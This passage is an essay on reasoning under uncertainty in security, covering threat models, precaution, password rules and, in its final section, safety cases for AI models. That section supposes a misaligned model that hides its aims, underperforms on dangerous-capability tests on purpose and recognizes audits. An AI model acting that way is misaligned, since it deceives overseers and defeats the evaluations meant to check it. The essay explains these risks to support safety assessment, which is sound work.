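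They also prove that every theory has some drawback of this kind. In their story, God gives a dying man a ticket guaranteeing one more year of happy life. The devil offers him a series of exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability that the ticket works by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the man has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night.

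A theory is reckless if it recommends all of the exchanges, and timid if it rejects some exchange no matter how large the increase in years. The only other option is to say each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find all three options unattractive.

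A company guarding against thieves can ignore this problem because its probabilities are a few percent and its losses are limited. Other people can't ignore it so easily. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) considers whether some theory underlies quantum physics, whether it would give major advantages in computing, and whether people could find and exploit it within a few decades. Even if these possibilities were a thousand times less likely than the paper estimates, their possible impact would still justify research, unless the right answer to Pascal's mugging is to discount such impacts substantially.

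*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a 2021 paper by Balfour, presents a version of Pascal's mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect the whole future of humanity. Hiller and Hasan reply that at least some of these chances cancel out. That seems right for the pint, since refusing to buy it could also change the future. Their reply doesn't help when there is a specific reason to think one choice is riskier than the other.

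### Precaution with a minimum of plausibility

Environmental law has its own rule for acting before the evidence is complete, called the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is mild because it only rules out one reason for delay, while stronger versions require people to act.

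The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that any version of the precautionary principle has to specify how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what people should then do. If the harm is a catastrophe and the evidence need only show that it is possible, the principle defeats itself. Greenhouse gases might cause a catastrophe, so the principle requires governments to restrict them. But the restrictions might cause an economic collapse that ends in nuclear war, so the principle also forbids them. Manson compared this to the old reply to Pascal's wager, which is that there may be a god who punishes believers.

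Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, made a related objection in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. Every option carries risks, so a strong precautionary principle forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between. A ban on genetically modified crops might prevent some unknown harm, but it might also deprive hungry people of food. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, especially when a vivid example comes to mind. He still accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided people also weigh the downsides of the precautions.

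Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, proposed a version in 2006 that meets much of this criticism. Borrowing from John Rawls, he recommends minimax, the rule of choosing the least bad worst outcome, but only when:

- people have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have unacceptable outcomes; and
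- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The last condition excludes Manson's nuclear war unless somebody can make the story credible. The other conditions exclude many more cases. The company with the payroll server has usable estimates of between 2% and 10% a year, so it doesn't need Gardiner's principle and should compare costs and losses as usual. For advanced AI, many people would accept that nobody has reliable probabilities and that some outcomes are unacceptable, but they would disagree about the gains. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases cares a great deal about what a cautious policy would give up, so the principle doesn't apply for that person.

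Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a harm is realistic only if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which the activity could cause it. Scientists understand how carbon dioxide warms the planet, but they have no comparable account of how a carbon tax would start a nuclear war. Steel also requires precautions to be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it doesn't also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of two precautions that would both work.

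For a hospital, these requirements would support assuming that a thief may get into the network, because everyone knows how that happens. But it is also obvious how a barrier that kept doctors from patients' records in an emergency could kill people, so the hospital would need a different barrier or a way for doctors to get past it.

Steel's requirement of a plausible mechanism is easy to meet. An imaginative engineer could describe one for thousands of attacks, and the requirement doesn't rank them. It also fits physical harms better than deliberate ones, since knowing how an employee could betray the company is little help in judging whether she wants to. Gardiner and Steel have good answers to the charge that precaution always contradicts itself, but a team that has used their conditions to discard the fantastic cases still has to compare the rest.

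New evidence can also make the danger behind a precaution implausible, and people are slow to respond when it does. In the early 1980s, many countries banned men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, since a waiting period covered recent infections that a test might miss. When Hansson wrote about this in 2020, many countries still had the lifetime ban, which gave patients no extra protection and reduced the number of donors.

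## Threat models and the limits they set on the assumed attacker

A thief with a stolen password is a serious possibility by Hansson's tests, but "a thief" is too vague to design a network against. The thief might be a teenager who paid ten dollars for the password or an intelligence service with forty people assigned to the theft. If engineers keep imagining someone stronger, they end up with an attacker who can do anything, and no network could withstand that. To set a limit, they write a threat model, which states what they are protecting, from whom, and what they assume the attacker can and cannot do.

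### A threat model for the payroll

The engineers start by identifying the asset to protect. "The payroll server" is too vague, because an attacker might want to read the salaries, block salary payments or steal the money. They decide that the list of bank accounts that receive salaries matters most, since anyone who could edit it could redirect salaries to themselves.

They then list the entry points, the places where an attack could begin. They find three: the sales laptops, the web page where employees look up their payslips, and the updates from the payroll software's maker.

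Engineers writing a threat model have to decide what the attacker wants, knows and can already do, and how much time and money the attacker will spend. They also write down what they are leaving out.

| | The team plans for | The team leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Full control of one sales account and laptop | Control of an administrator's account; breaking modern encryption |
| Knowledge | The network's layout and the software it runs | The administrators' passwords |
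| Aim | Stealing salaries | Destroying the company at any cost |
| Budget | $50,000 and three months | The budget of a national intelligence service |

The threat model turns the worry that "something could go wrong with the payroll" into a specific claim that an attacker who controls one sales account, knows the network layout and spends up to $50,000 over three months cannot change where a salary goes. The company can hire testers, give them a sales laptop and a network diagram, and see whether they can redirect a salary. The claim doesn't cover an attacker with a stolen administrator password. The company should plan for that too, using a separate threat model.

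A threat model includes the attacker's budget because an attack has to be worth what it costs. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor argues that defenders win when breaking in costs more than it earns, contrary to the common saying in security that attackers need only one flaw while defenders have to be perfect. Suppose a thief could collect $300,000 on one payday but has only a one-in-ten chance of succeeding. The attempt is worth $30,000 on average, so a thief who would have to spend $50,000 on it should choose another target. The company can lower the thief's odds without fixing any flaws, for example by watching for changes to the list of accounts.

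This reasoning fails if the team assumes the wrong attacker. A foreign agency that wants one employee's home address doesn't care what the salaries are worth. Gaynor warns that a team that plans for amateurs but faces Russian military intelligence is "going to have a bad time", and recommends erring on the side of caution.

A threat model can also miss an attack altogether. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, distinguishes between attacks that a team placed outside its model and attacks it never considered, such as recovering the cropped part of an Android picture. The right-hand column of the table lists only attacks placed outside the model.

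### The enemy knows the design

The engineers gave their attacker a full description of the network, although most thieves wouldn't have one. They were following a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in France, published in 1883 in a list of requirements for military ciphers. The rule was that a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, so only the key has to stay secret. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later stated the assumption as "the enemy knows the system".

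Kerckhoffs's principle makes sense because many people have to know a design and replacing it takes a long time. An army can change a key in minutes but may need years to replace a captured cipher machine. The help-desk worker who sold credit reports already knew from his job how the bureaus' customers got access.

The principle assumes the worst case for the design, which the attacker knows, but not for the key, which the attacker lacks. It also doesn't imply that hiding things is useless. Microsoft's *Security baseline (DRAFT) for Windows 10 v1903 and Windows Server v1903*, a 2019 list of recommended settings, says that renaming the built-in administrator account can reduce some threats but is "less than a speedbump" against others. The company can rename the account, but it shouldn't rely on the new name when it claims that the payroll is safe.

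### The attacker a nuclear plant must withstand

The payroll team chose which attacker to defend against, but the US government makes that choice for the country's nuclear power plants. Since 1979, the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have included a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a plant's defenses must stop "with high assurance". The text in the eCFR includes a "determined violent external assault", attacks by stealth, and deception. The attackers may come as one group through one entrance or as several groups through several entrances.

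The NRC doesn't publish the full details, but the version from the 1990s is well known. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, plants had to be able to stop one team of three people, helped by one employee who would give them information but not join the attack. This had hardly changed since the 1970s, when it was widely assumed that intelligence agencies would detect any conspiracy of more than a few people.

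The NRC required plant owners to be able to defeat an attack by three people. This was a standard rather than a prediction, so a plant could meet it even if nobody ever attacked. But the NRC based the number on a belief about conspiracies, and the nineteen hijackers of 11 September 2001 showed that the belief was wrong.

The NRC later strengthened the design basis threat. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that the revised rule covered attacks by water and over the internet, and added attackers "willing to kill or be killed". The rule did not cover attacks from the air, which the NRC left mainly to the military and the aviation authorities. A design basis threat therefore also divides responsibility, since someone other than the plant's owner has to deal with the attacks it excludes.

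The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tested nuclear plants with mock attacks since 1991. In April 2026 the commissioners voted to stop leading these exercises by 2028, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Plant owners will then run the exercises themselves while the NRC observes. Owners know their plants best, but they also want them to pass.

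Two months later, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed a wider revision of the security rules. The NRC said the new rules would address "credible risks" and reduce unnecessary burdens while keeping protection strong. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the aim was to save owners money and that plants would become easier to attack. The word "credible" alone can't settle this dispute, because someone has to specify the number of attackers and their weapons before anyone can test a plant.

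### Why the worst case suits an opponent

Worst-case reasoning works better in security than it does against nature, mainly because attackers may search for weaknesses and natural hazards don't. A burglar, for example, may walk around a house until he finds a loose window.

Suppose there are three routes to the payroll server. An attack would succeed 1% of the time on each of two routes and 40% of the time on the third. An accident that struck a route at random would get through 14% of the time. An attacker who knows the routes will take the third and succeed 40% of the time. If the company makes one of the strong routes perfectly secure, accidents will get through 13.7% of the time, and the attacker will still succeed 40% of the time. If it instead reduces the success rate on the weak route to 4%, accidents will get through 2% of the time and the attacker will succeed 4% of the time.

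With an attacker like this, the worst route is also the one to expect, so planning for it isn't pessimistic.

Real attackers have less freedom than a widely used textbook suggests when it says that they "can (and will) use any means they can". Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, objects that much of what can happen never does. For example, an attacker could steal a password by looking over someone's shoulder, but guessing it or recording keystrokes usually takes less effort. Attackers also don't know everything, and changing methods takes effort. Herley thinks that probability estimates become very useful once a team assumes realistic limits like these.

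None of this changes the chance that there is an intruder in the first place.

### Choosing with a range of probabilities

A company may still be unable to settle on one probability. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule for people who have a set of probabilities instead of a single one. For each option, they work out the expected value under every probability in the set and note the lowest result. They then choose the option whose lowest result is highest. In symbols, if P is the set, they choose the option a that maximizes

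min over p in P of E_p[value of a].

Suppose the company thinks that its chance of a breach costing $20 million this year is between 1% and 10%. It can do nothing. It can divide its network for $500,000, which would prevent half of the loss. Or it can pay $1.2 million to an outside firm that will run the payroll and cover any loss. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

| Chance of the breach | Do nothing | Divide the network | Outside firm |
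|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 6.5% | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

No option costs less as the chance of a breach rises, so each option's worst result is at the top of the range. If the range is 1% to 10%, the worst results are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2, and the company should hire the outside firm. If the range stops at 6.5%, the company should divide its network, and if it stops at 4%, the company should do nothing.

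So the same rule gives three different answers, depending only on the top of the range. Lowering the bottom from 1% to zero would not change the answers. If the range ran from 0% to 100%, the rule would become Wald's minimax, and the company should be willing to pay the outside firm up to $10.5 million.

A security vendor can therefore make a sale by persuading the company to put the top of its range at 10% instead of 4%, even if nobody's best estimate has changed. The top of the range needs its own evidence, such as the record of serious losses at similar companies, with some allowance for unreported losses. A figure belongs in the range if someone can defend it on grounds other than that nobody can rule it out.

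The rule is also expensive when the top of the range is well supported but unlikely. If the company thought every value from 1% to 10% equally likely, the average would be 5.5%, and dividing the network would be the cheapest option, at an expected $1.05 million. By hiring the outside firm, the company pays an extra $150,000 for caution. That may be sensible if a $20 million loss would bankrupt it, but it should then give the size of the loss as its reason.

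### Why security measures accumulate

A team may find it very hard to show that a security measure already in place was a mistake. Herley thinks this difficulty is inherent in how people justify security. They can observe that a system is insecure when somebody breaks into it, but they can never observe that it is secure, because somebody may break in tomorrow.

The claim that a measure such as long passwords is necessary for security means that every system that will never be breached has that measure. To refute it, a critic would have to find a system that lacks the measure and will never be breached. But nobody can identify any system that will never be breached, so no observation can refute the claim.

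Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble. Someone who thinks passwords should be longer can reply that his luck will run out. Another fifteen years without trouble wouldn't disprove this, because the prediction has no deadline.

By contrast, a single theft from someone with a long password refutes the claim that long passwords are *enough* for security. New attacks therefore give people reasons to add security measures, but nothing that happens shows them that they have too many and could remove some.

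Herley considers several ways a team could justify a security measure. It could define security as meeting a list of goals, which it can check. A successful attack would then show that the list was too short, but nothing would show that it was too long. The team could say that a breach *can* happen without the measure, but this is true of anything that the measure doesn't make impossible. It could offer a mathematical proof, but proofs start from assumptions about attackers.

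Those assumptions are of two kinds, which match the two columns of the payroll team's threat model. The team assumes that its attacker cannot break modern encryption. If that underestimates the attacker, a successful attack will eventually reveal the mistake. The team also assumes that its attacker can take over a sales account. If that overestimates the attacker, perhaps because no thief will ever be interested in the company, nothing will reveal the mistake.

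"Assume breach" is an assumption about what attackers can do, and experience doesn't correct assumptions of that kind. A security team could go decades without an intruder and never find out that it was wrong to assume one. This is a better reason to be suspicious of the assumption than the lack of evidence that troubled Clifford.

### A hundred passwords

Computer users have long heard that they should use strong passwords and never reuse them. Each rule helps against some attacks. For example, if a thief steals a customer's password from a shopping site, it won't open the customer's bank account if they used a different password there.

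A reasonably strong random password contains 40 bits of information, the equivalent of 40 coin tosses, so someone with 100 accounts must remember 4,000 bits. They must also remember which password belongs to which account. There are 100! ways to match them, which adds log₂(100!), or about 525 bits. The total is roughly 4,525 random bits, as much as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot conclude in *Password Portfolios and the Finite-Effort User* that the two rules give users an impossible task as the number of accounts grows. Herley attributes such rules to the mistake of treating every measure that is enough to stop a particular attack as necessary. People who add these rules one at a time may not notice that nobody can follow them all.

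A password manager, a program that stores passwords, makes the task possible for people who use one. But the rules were addressed to everyone, including people who had to rely on memory.

Herley's argument also explains why security advice is hard to rank. If every measure is necessary, none can be ranked above another. In his slides for a talk, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (Herley, 2016), he asks which measures an ordinary person can skip among those that protect Edward Snowden, who leaked the NSA's secrets. He cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed greatly about which advice matters most.

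### Saying when a measure should help

Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. A company might replace "everyone needs long passwords" with the claim that thieves who steal its file of scrambled passwords will break into a smaller share of the accounts with long passwords than of those with short ones. If thieves steal the file and break into the same share of both, the claim is false. The condition has to be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because a defender of the measure can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

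In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley says people should describe what evidence would convince them that they are wrong. A security team should be able to do this for a password rule, just as a physicist can for Newton's laws.

Refutation is a demanding standard, though, and it isn't always clear which claims can be refuted. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, note that the philosopher Karl Popper, who made refutability the mark of science, once called Darwinism untestable and later changed his mind. Evidence can also count against a measure without refuting it. In another article, Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot observe that organizations with strict rules about which characters a password must contain appear to fare no better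 than those without. This should lower confidence in the rules, even though a supporter can still say that the attacks are yet to come.

A team also doesn't have to claim that a measure is necessary. The rule for buying precautions requires only that the measure prevent enough loss to justify its price, so a team can defend the payroll barrier while admitting that some companies will do fine without one. The team still needs evidence of how much loss the barrier prevents, which is a smaller version of Herley's problem.

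### The trouble with lifeboats

Herley points out that passengers on a ship with lifeboats have the same voyage as passengers on a ship without them, unless the ship sinks. Finding no difference therefore doesn't show that a measure is useless. The example is also a hard test of his remedy. The owner can easily state the condition under which lifeboats save lives, which is that the ship sinks, but most ships never sink, so most owners will never see the difference.

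One answer is to create the condition artificially. A ship's crew can lower the lifeboats in harbor, count the seats and time how long they take to fill. Mock attacks on nuclear plants test guards and fences in the same way, and testers with a sales laptop can test the barrier protecting payroll. Such trials can show that a measure would fail when needed, but not how often it will be needed.

Another answer is to combine the experience of many owners. Suppose a measure halves a company's annual chance of a serious loss from 2% to 1%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need to follow about 470 companies with the measure and 470 without it for five years to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A large insurer could collect that much data, but a single company could not. To detect a halving in the risk of an attack that strikes one user in a million each year, each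 group would need more than nine million users over the same five years. Combining records won't help much with a disaster that has never happened to anyone.

A review date can help if the reviewers ask whether the reasons for a security measure still hold. The server may have moved, the attack may no longer work, or a cheaper measure may do the same job. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 95% chance that five years will pass without one, so five years without a disaster are almost no reason to remove a safeguard against it. The reviewers can also decide in advance that the measure will lapse unless someone who wants to keep it makes the case for it again.

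A limit on the total money and effort spent on security forces a team to choose, since a new measure has to replace an old one. But the limit doesn't show which measure is useless, and the easiest one to cut may be one that is vital in an emergency but has never been used. A limit works best on measures that take money or effort every day. Herley points out that waste matters less when most of the work is done once, as in checking the mathematics of a cipher, than when people have to keep making an effort.

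Precautions against rare disasters can cause other disasters. In 1915 the passenger ship *Eastland* rolled over at its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people. It had always been unstable, and the historian George Hilton argued that the lifeboats and rafts its owners added after the *Titanic* sank made it top-heavy enough to capsize. To discover this beforehand, someone would have had to test the whole ship with the boats on board, not just the boats.

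### How forced password changes ended

For decades, many organizations made everyone change their password every month or every few months. In *Security Myths and Passwords* (CERIAS, 2006), Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, tried to trace the origin of the rule. As best he could find, contractors for the US Defense Department had once calculated that their mainframe would take several months to try every possible password, so they told people to change passwords every month.

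This was a reasonable conclusion from a specific threat model, in which the attacker had one mainframe and had to try every password. Then computers became faster and joined networks, and thieves found easier methods, such as recording what people typed. The rule stayed in use although the threat had changed. Auditors came to expect it as "best practice", and organizations adopted it without knowing about the calculation behind it.

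In *Time to rethink mandatory password changes* (2016), Lorrie Cranor, then chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, described the evidence against forcing people to change their passwords regularly. Researchers at the University of North Carolina had obtained the old passwords from more than 10,000 closed accounts whose owners had to change them every three months. People tended to make small changes, such as raising a number by one or replacing an S with a dollar sign. For 17% of the accounts, researchers who knew one password could find the next in fewer than five guesses. An attacker who also had a stolen file of scrambled passwords, and so could keep guessing without being locked out, could find the current password for 41% of accounts within three seconds each.

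Other research suggested that people who expect to change a password soon choose a weaker one. Cranor acknowledged that nobody had yet run a controlled study of how the rule affected behavior.

Microsoft dropped the rule from its recommended settings in 2019, and its explanation comes close to what Herley asked for. Forced changes help only if someone steals a password and uses it before it expires. If nobody steals the password, there is no reason to change it, and if the company knows that someone has, it should change it at once. Forced changes can therefore help only with thefts that nobody has noticed. Under Microsoft's earlier 60-day limit, a thief who stole a password at a random moment would have an average of 30 days to use it, which is more than enough time to steal a company's payroll.

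A reader who tested companies' defenses for a living called the decision a mistake. He often used old collections of stolen passwords, and a password stolen a year earlier still worked if its owner had never changed it. This is the strongest case for the rule, because a forced change would have stopped at least some of these attacks. But a company can deal with them more directly by checking passwords against lists of stolen ones and requiring a second proof of identity.

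Auditors helped keep the password-expiry rule in place. Microsoft noted that companies with much better protections could still lose marks in an audit for letting passwords last a year, and that some companies cared more about the audit than about security. One reader commented that his compliance department would keep the rule until the industry's standards changed.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already advised against forcing people to change their passwords periodically, and its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) prohibited the practice. Organizations that follow the guidelines must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. People can take years to learn that advice has been withdrawn, even when the withdrawal is clear. In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, a public comment on a draft, Hickford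 (2024) told NIST that many security professionals still thought the agency recommended periodic changes.

So people can sometimes remove a security measure, although Herley is right that it took decades. They worked out when the measure was supposed to help and found that it helped very little even then. They did this without finding a system that was certain to stay secure.

Forced password changes were a small version of "assume breach", since they treated every password as stolen without evidence of a theft. The assumption was reasonable, and thieves were still stealing passwords when the practice was abandoned. But forced changes were a poor response, because a thief could often guess the next password or finish using the stolen one before it expired.

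## Worst-case assumptions in AI safety cases

Organizations kept forcing people to change their passwords partly because few of those enforcing the rule knew the calculation behind it. In industries where a failure can kill people, companies often have to write down their reasoning in a safety case. AI developers have begun to borrow the idea, and they have to decide what a safety case should assume about a model that has shown no sign of hidden aims but might be good at hiding them.

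### Claims, evidence and assumptions

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the car, healthcare and construction industries have since adopted them. A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system. Its author breaks that claim into smaller ones that would together make it true, and continues until evidence can support each one directly. At every step, the author has to argue why the smaller claims are enough, and the safety case also lists the assumptions.

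The company with the payroll server could write a short safety case. Its main claim might be that a thief who controls a sales account cannot steal the salaries. This would follow if the thief could neither change the list of bank accounts nor redirect a payment in any other way. The testers' report supports the claim about the list, but the claim about other ways is harder to support because the testers tried only the ones they thought of. The case also states the assumption that the thief has no administrator's password, so a reader who doubts it can challenge it directly.

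*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar case for an AI model. The case's main claim is that releasing the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Its two sub-claims are that the model would not significantly help attackers with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Feakins and colleagues object that the template for this case goes straight from the claim about new attacks to the evidence, with no argument between them. Readers therefore cannot see why the test results should rule out attacks that nobody has invented yet.

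### Which arguments need a probability of misalignment

Developers have three main ways to argue that a model won't cause severe harm. They can argue that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried (an inability argument), that it could but safeguards would contain the harm (a control argument), or that it wouldn't try, because it isn't misaligned (a trustworthiness argument).

Let M mean that the model is misaligned, and H that it causes severe harm. Then

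P(H) = P(M)P(H|M) + P(not M)P(H|not M).

Inability and control arguments are about P(H|M), the chance of harm if the model is misaligned. They assume misalignment without claiming it exists, just as the company's engineers assumed that someone had taken over a sales account. If a developer can show that P(H|M) is at most 1%, misalignment adds at most one percentage point to the risk, whether P(M), the chance that the model is misaligned, is 0.1% or 50%.

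A trustworthiness argument needs an estimate of P(M), the probability that the model is misaligned. If the developer puts P(M) at 5% and can't say anything about what a misaligned model would do, misalignment could add as much as five percentage points to the estimated risk.

Assuming that a model is misaligned also changes how to interpret tests of its abilities. A student who wants to avoid the advanced French class can fail the placement exam on purpose, and a misaligned model might do badly on a test of dangerous skills in the same way. An inability argument therefore needs a sub-claim that the tests would have revealed the ability even if the model had tried to hide it.

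Inability arguments are also becoming harder to make as models improve. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes six months of work on a report about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that required information from hundreds of people. Bowman said that without monitoring, current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things", and that dividing the case into capability, alignment and control had proved inadequate for these models. A developer in that position has to combine several incomplete arguments and work out how much doubt remains.

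### Why the doubt outweighs the claim

Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the chance of severe harm from its model is at most one in a thousand. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows that the overall risk consistent with that confidence could be about fifty times higher than one in a thousand.

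Let p be the system's true, unknown probability of failure. An expert will say only that p is at most y, with confidence 1 − x. The overall chance of failure is the average of p, weighted by how likely the expert thinks each value is.

To find the largest average the expert's statement allows, make every unknown as bad as possible. If the claim is right, p could be as high as y, so put all of the 1 − x there. If the claim is wrong, p could be as high as 1, meaning certain failure, so put all of the x there. The average is then

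(1 − x)y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

With x = 0.05 and y = 0.001, this is 0.05 + 0.001 − 0.00005, or about 5.1%, nearly all of which comes from the 5% doubt.

| Confidence in the claim | Claimed chance of failure | Highest overall chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 5.1% |
| 95% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.0% |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 99.91% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |

Making the claim a thousand times stronger hardly lowers the overall figure. A developer who wants a lower figure has to reduce the doubt about the claim. With a claim of one in ten thousand, an overall figure of one in a thousand would require 99.91% confidence in the claim.

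Bishop and colleagues developed the bound after a dispute over Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The software meant to shut the reactor down in an emergency had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, and experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that a limit of once in 1,000 was enough, partly because the reactor had a simpler backup system that didn't rely on software. Regulators accepted the less strict limit, but nobody had said how confident they needed to be, or whether being confident enough meant treating the number as true. In Cohen's terms, they had accepted the number without a rule for when to do so. The bound gives experts a number they can treat as true without understating the risk.

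The bound assumes the worst case, that the system always fails if the claim is wrong. Successful operation can lower it. If an expert is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands, the bound starts at about 1.05%. One success rules out a system that always fails, and lowers the bound to 0.30%. After 50 successes it is 0.057%, close to the original claim of 0.05%. More successes can't lower it below 0.05% unless the expert makes a further claim, for instance that the system might have no faults.

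These improvements require that the demands be typical of real use and that someone notice every failure. Both conditions are plausible for a reactor's shutdown software, but either could fail for a misaligned model that recognizes an audit or does harm that nobody detects.

Another way to lower the bound is to show that things wouldn't be so bad if the main claim were wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives the example of new airliner models. Suppose 90% of them have at most a one in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, and the other 10% have a one in 100 chance. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight. This is alarming, but far below the 10% that would follow if the bad models always crashed. Strigini uses the term "backup claim" for a statement about what happens if the main claim fails.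 Such claims would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see them, and Strigini thinks the regulators are right.

A backup claim is the best reason to put a worst-case assumption in an AI safety case. Suppose the developer can add that even if its main claim is wrong and the model is misaligned, the chance of severe harm is at most 10%. The bound falls from 5.1% to

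0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.6%.

If the developer is only 90% confident in the backup claim and assumes that disaster is certain if the claim is false, the bound is about 1.0%, still a fifth of the earlier bound. The developer gets this improvement without any evidence that the model is misaligned.

The 90% confidence in the backup claim must apply to cases where the main claim is wrong. If the main claim is wrong because the model hides things better than anyone thought, the backup claim may be wrong for the same reason. The backup claim should therefore rest on different evidence from the main claim, just as the backup system at Sizewell B used different technology from the software it backed up.

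Doubt also adds up over a long argument. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the cyberattack case with seven parts, all of which had to be true. They calculated that, if the parts are independent, 95% confidence in the fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They think developers would struggle to reach that level even for the fragment, and more so for a complete case. Several different arguments for the same claim would help, because the claim could still be supported if one of them failed.

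### Deciding when to stop doubting

A developer needs to know which doubts about a safety case to work on and when it has done enough. Engineers call a specific doubt of this kind a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists some that apply to almost any case, such as the possibility that whoever wrote the case overlooked a hazard or was influenced by personal bias.

A team can often answer a defeater by turning it into another claim that needs evidence. For example, the company's engineers could have answered a worry about forgotten connections by claiming that no machine links sales to payroll, and recording how they found and disconnected the old backup server. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a method of the same name that includes recording doubts in this way. Later readers can see which objections the team considered and judge the answers.

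Assurance 2.0 also offers a rule for when to stop examining doubts, which *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) calls a "practical indefeasibility criterion for justified belief". In philosophy, a belief is indefeasible if no further truth would undermine the reasons for it. Nobody can check a belief against every truth, so the engineering version only requires the team to examine every credible doubt and either resolve it or show that what remains is small enough to accept. The team can stop once it has done this and doesn't expect new information to change the decision.

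The rule lets a team finish without being certain, but how it applies depends on which doubts count as credible. A doubt about an audit is credible if some evidence supports it, as is now the case for the worry about test awareness. Someone might also suggest that the model recognizes auditors by a method that nobody can describe and no experiment could reveal, but the same could be said of any model, however safe, so it gives the developer no reason to delay this one.

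Some credible doubts, which Barrett and colleagues call contextual doubts, concern things outside the developer's control. For example, a developer may test its model as a coding assistant and then find that a customer has put it in charge of a hospital's records. The developer can't settle this doubt before release, but it can keep checking whether people use the model as its safety case assumes.

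The people who judge credibility may also want to release the model. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend giving challengers from outside the company the explicit job of finding flaws in the safety case.

Even the prospect of outside review can help. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its first search for break-ins missed some records because, to save time, it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. It discovered the gap while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, before METR had seen the records.

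### The Nimrod and the case for starting from "unsafe"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air. All fourteen people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades. The plane had a safety case, completed the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case should have caught the danger but was full of errors. It left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. He thought the deeper problem was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. People treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. Clifford's shipowner reassured himself in much the same way, by remembering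 how many voyages his ship had survived.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, gave a general version of this warning in a 2011 paper on safety cases. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe, as they traditionally do when they analyze hazards.

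Starting from "unsafe" in this sense means looking for ways a system could fail, even if you believe it is safe. Someone who was 99% sure that the Nimrod was sound could still have spent a month looking for ways it might catch fire, and would have had a fair chance of finding the pipe. The approach can also go wrong, as it did for the analysts who started by believing that Iraq possessed banned weapons and read everything as confirmation. A team that starts from "unsafe" therefore needs a stopping rule like the one in Assurance 2.0.

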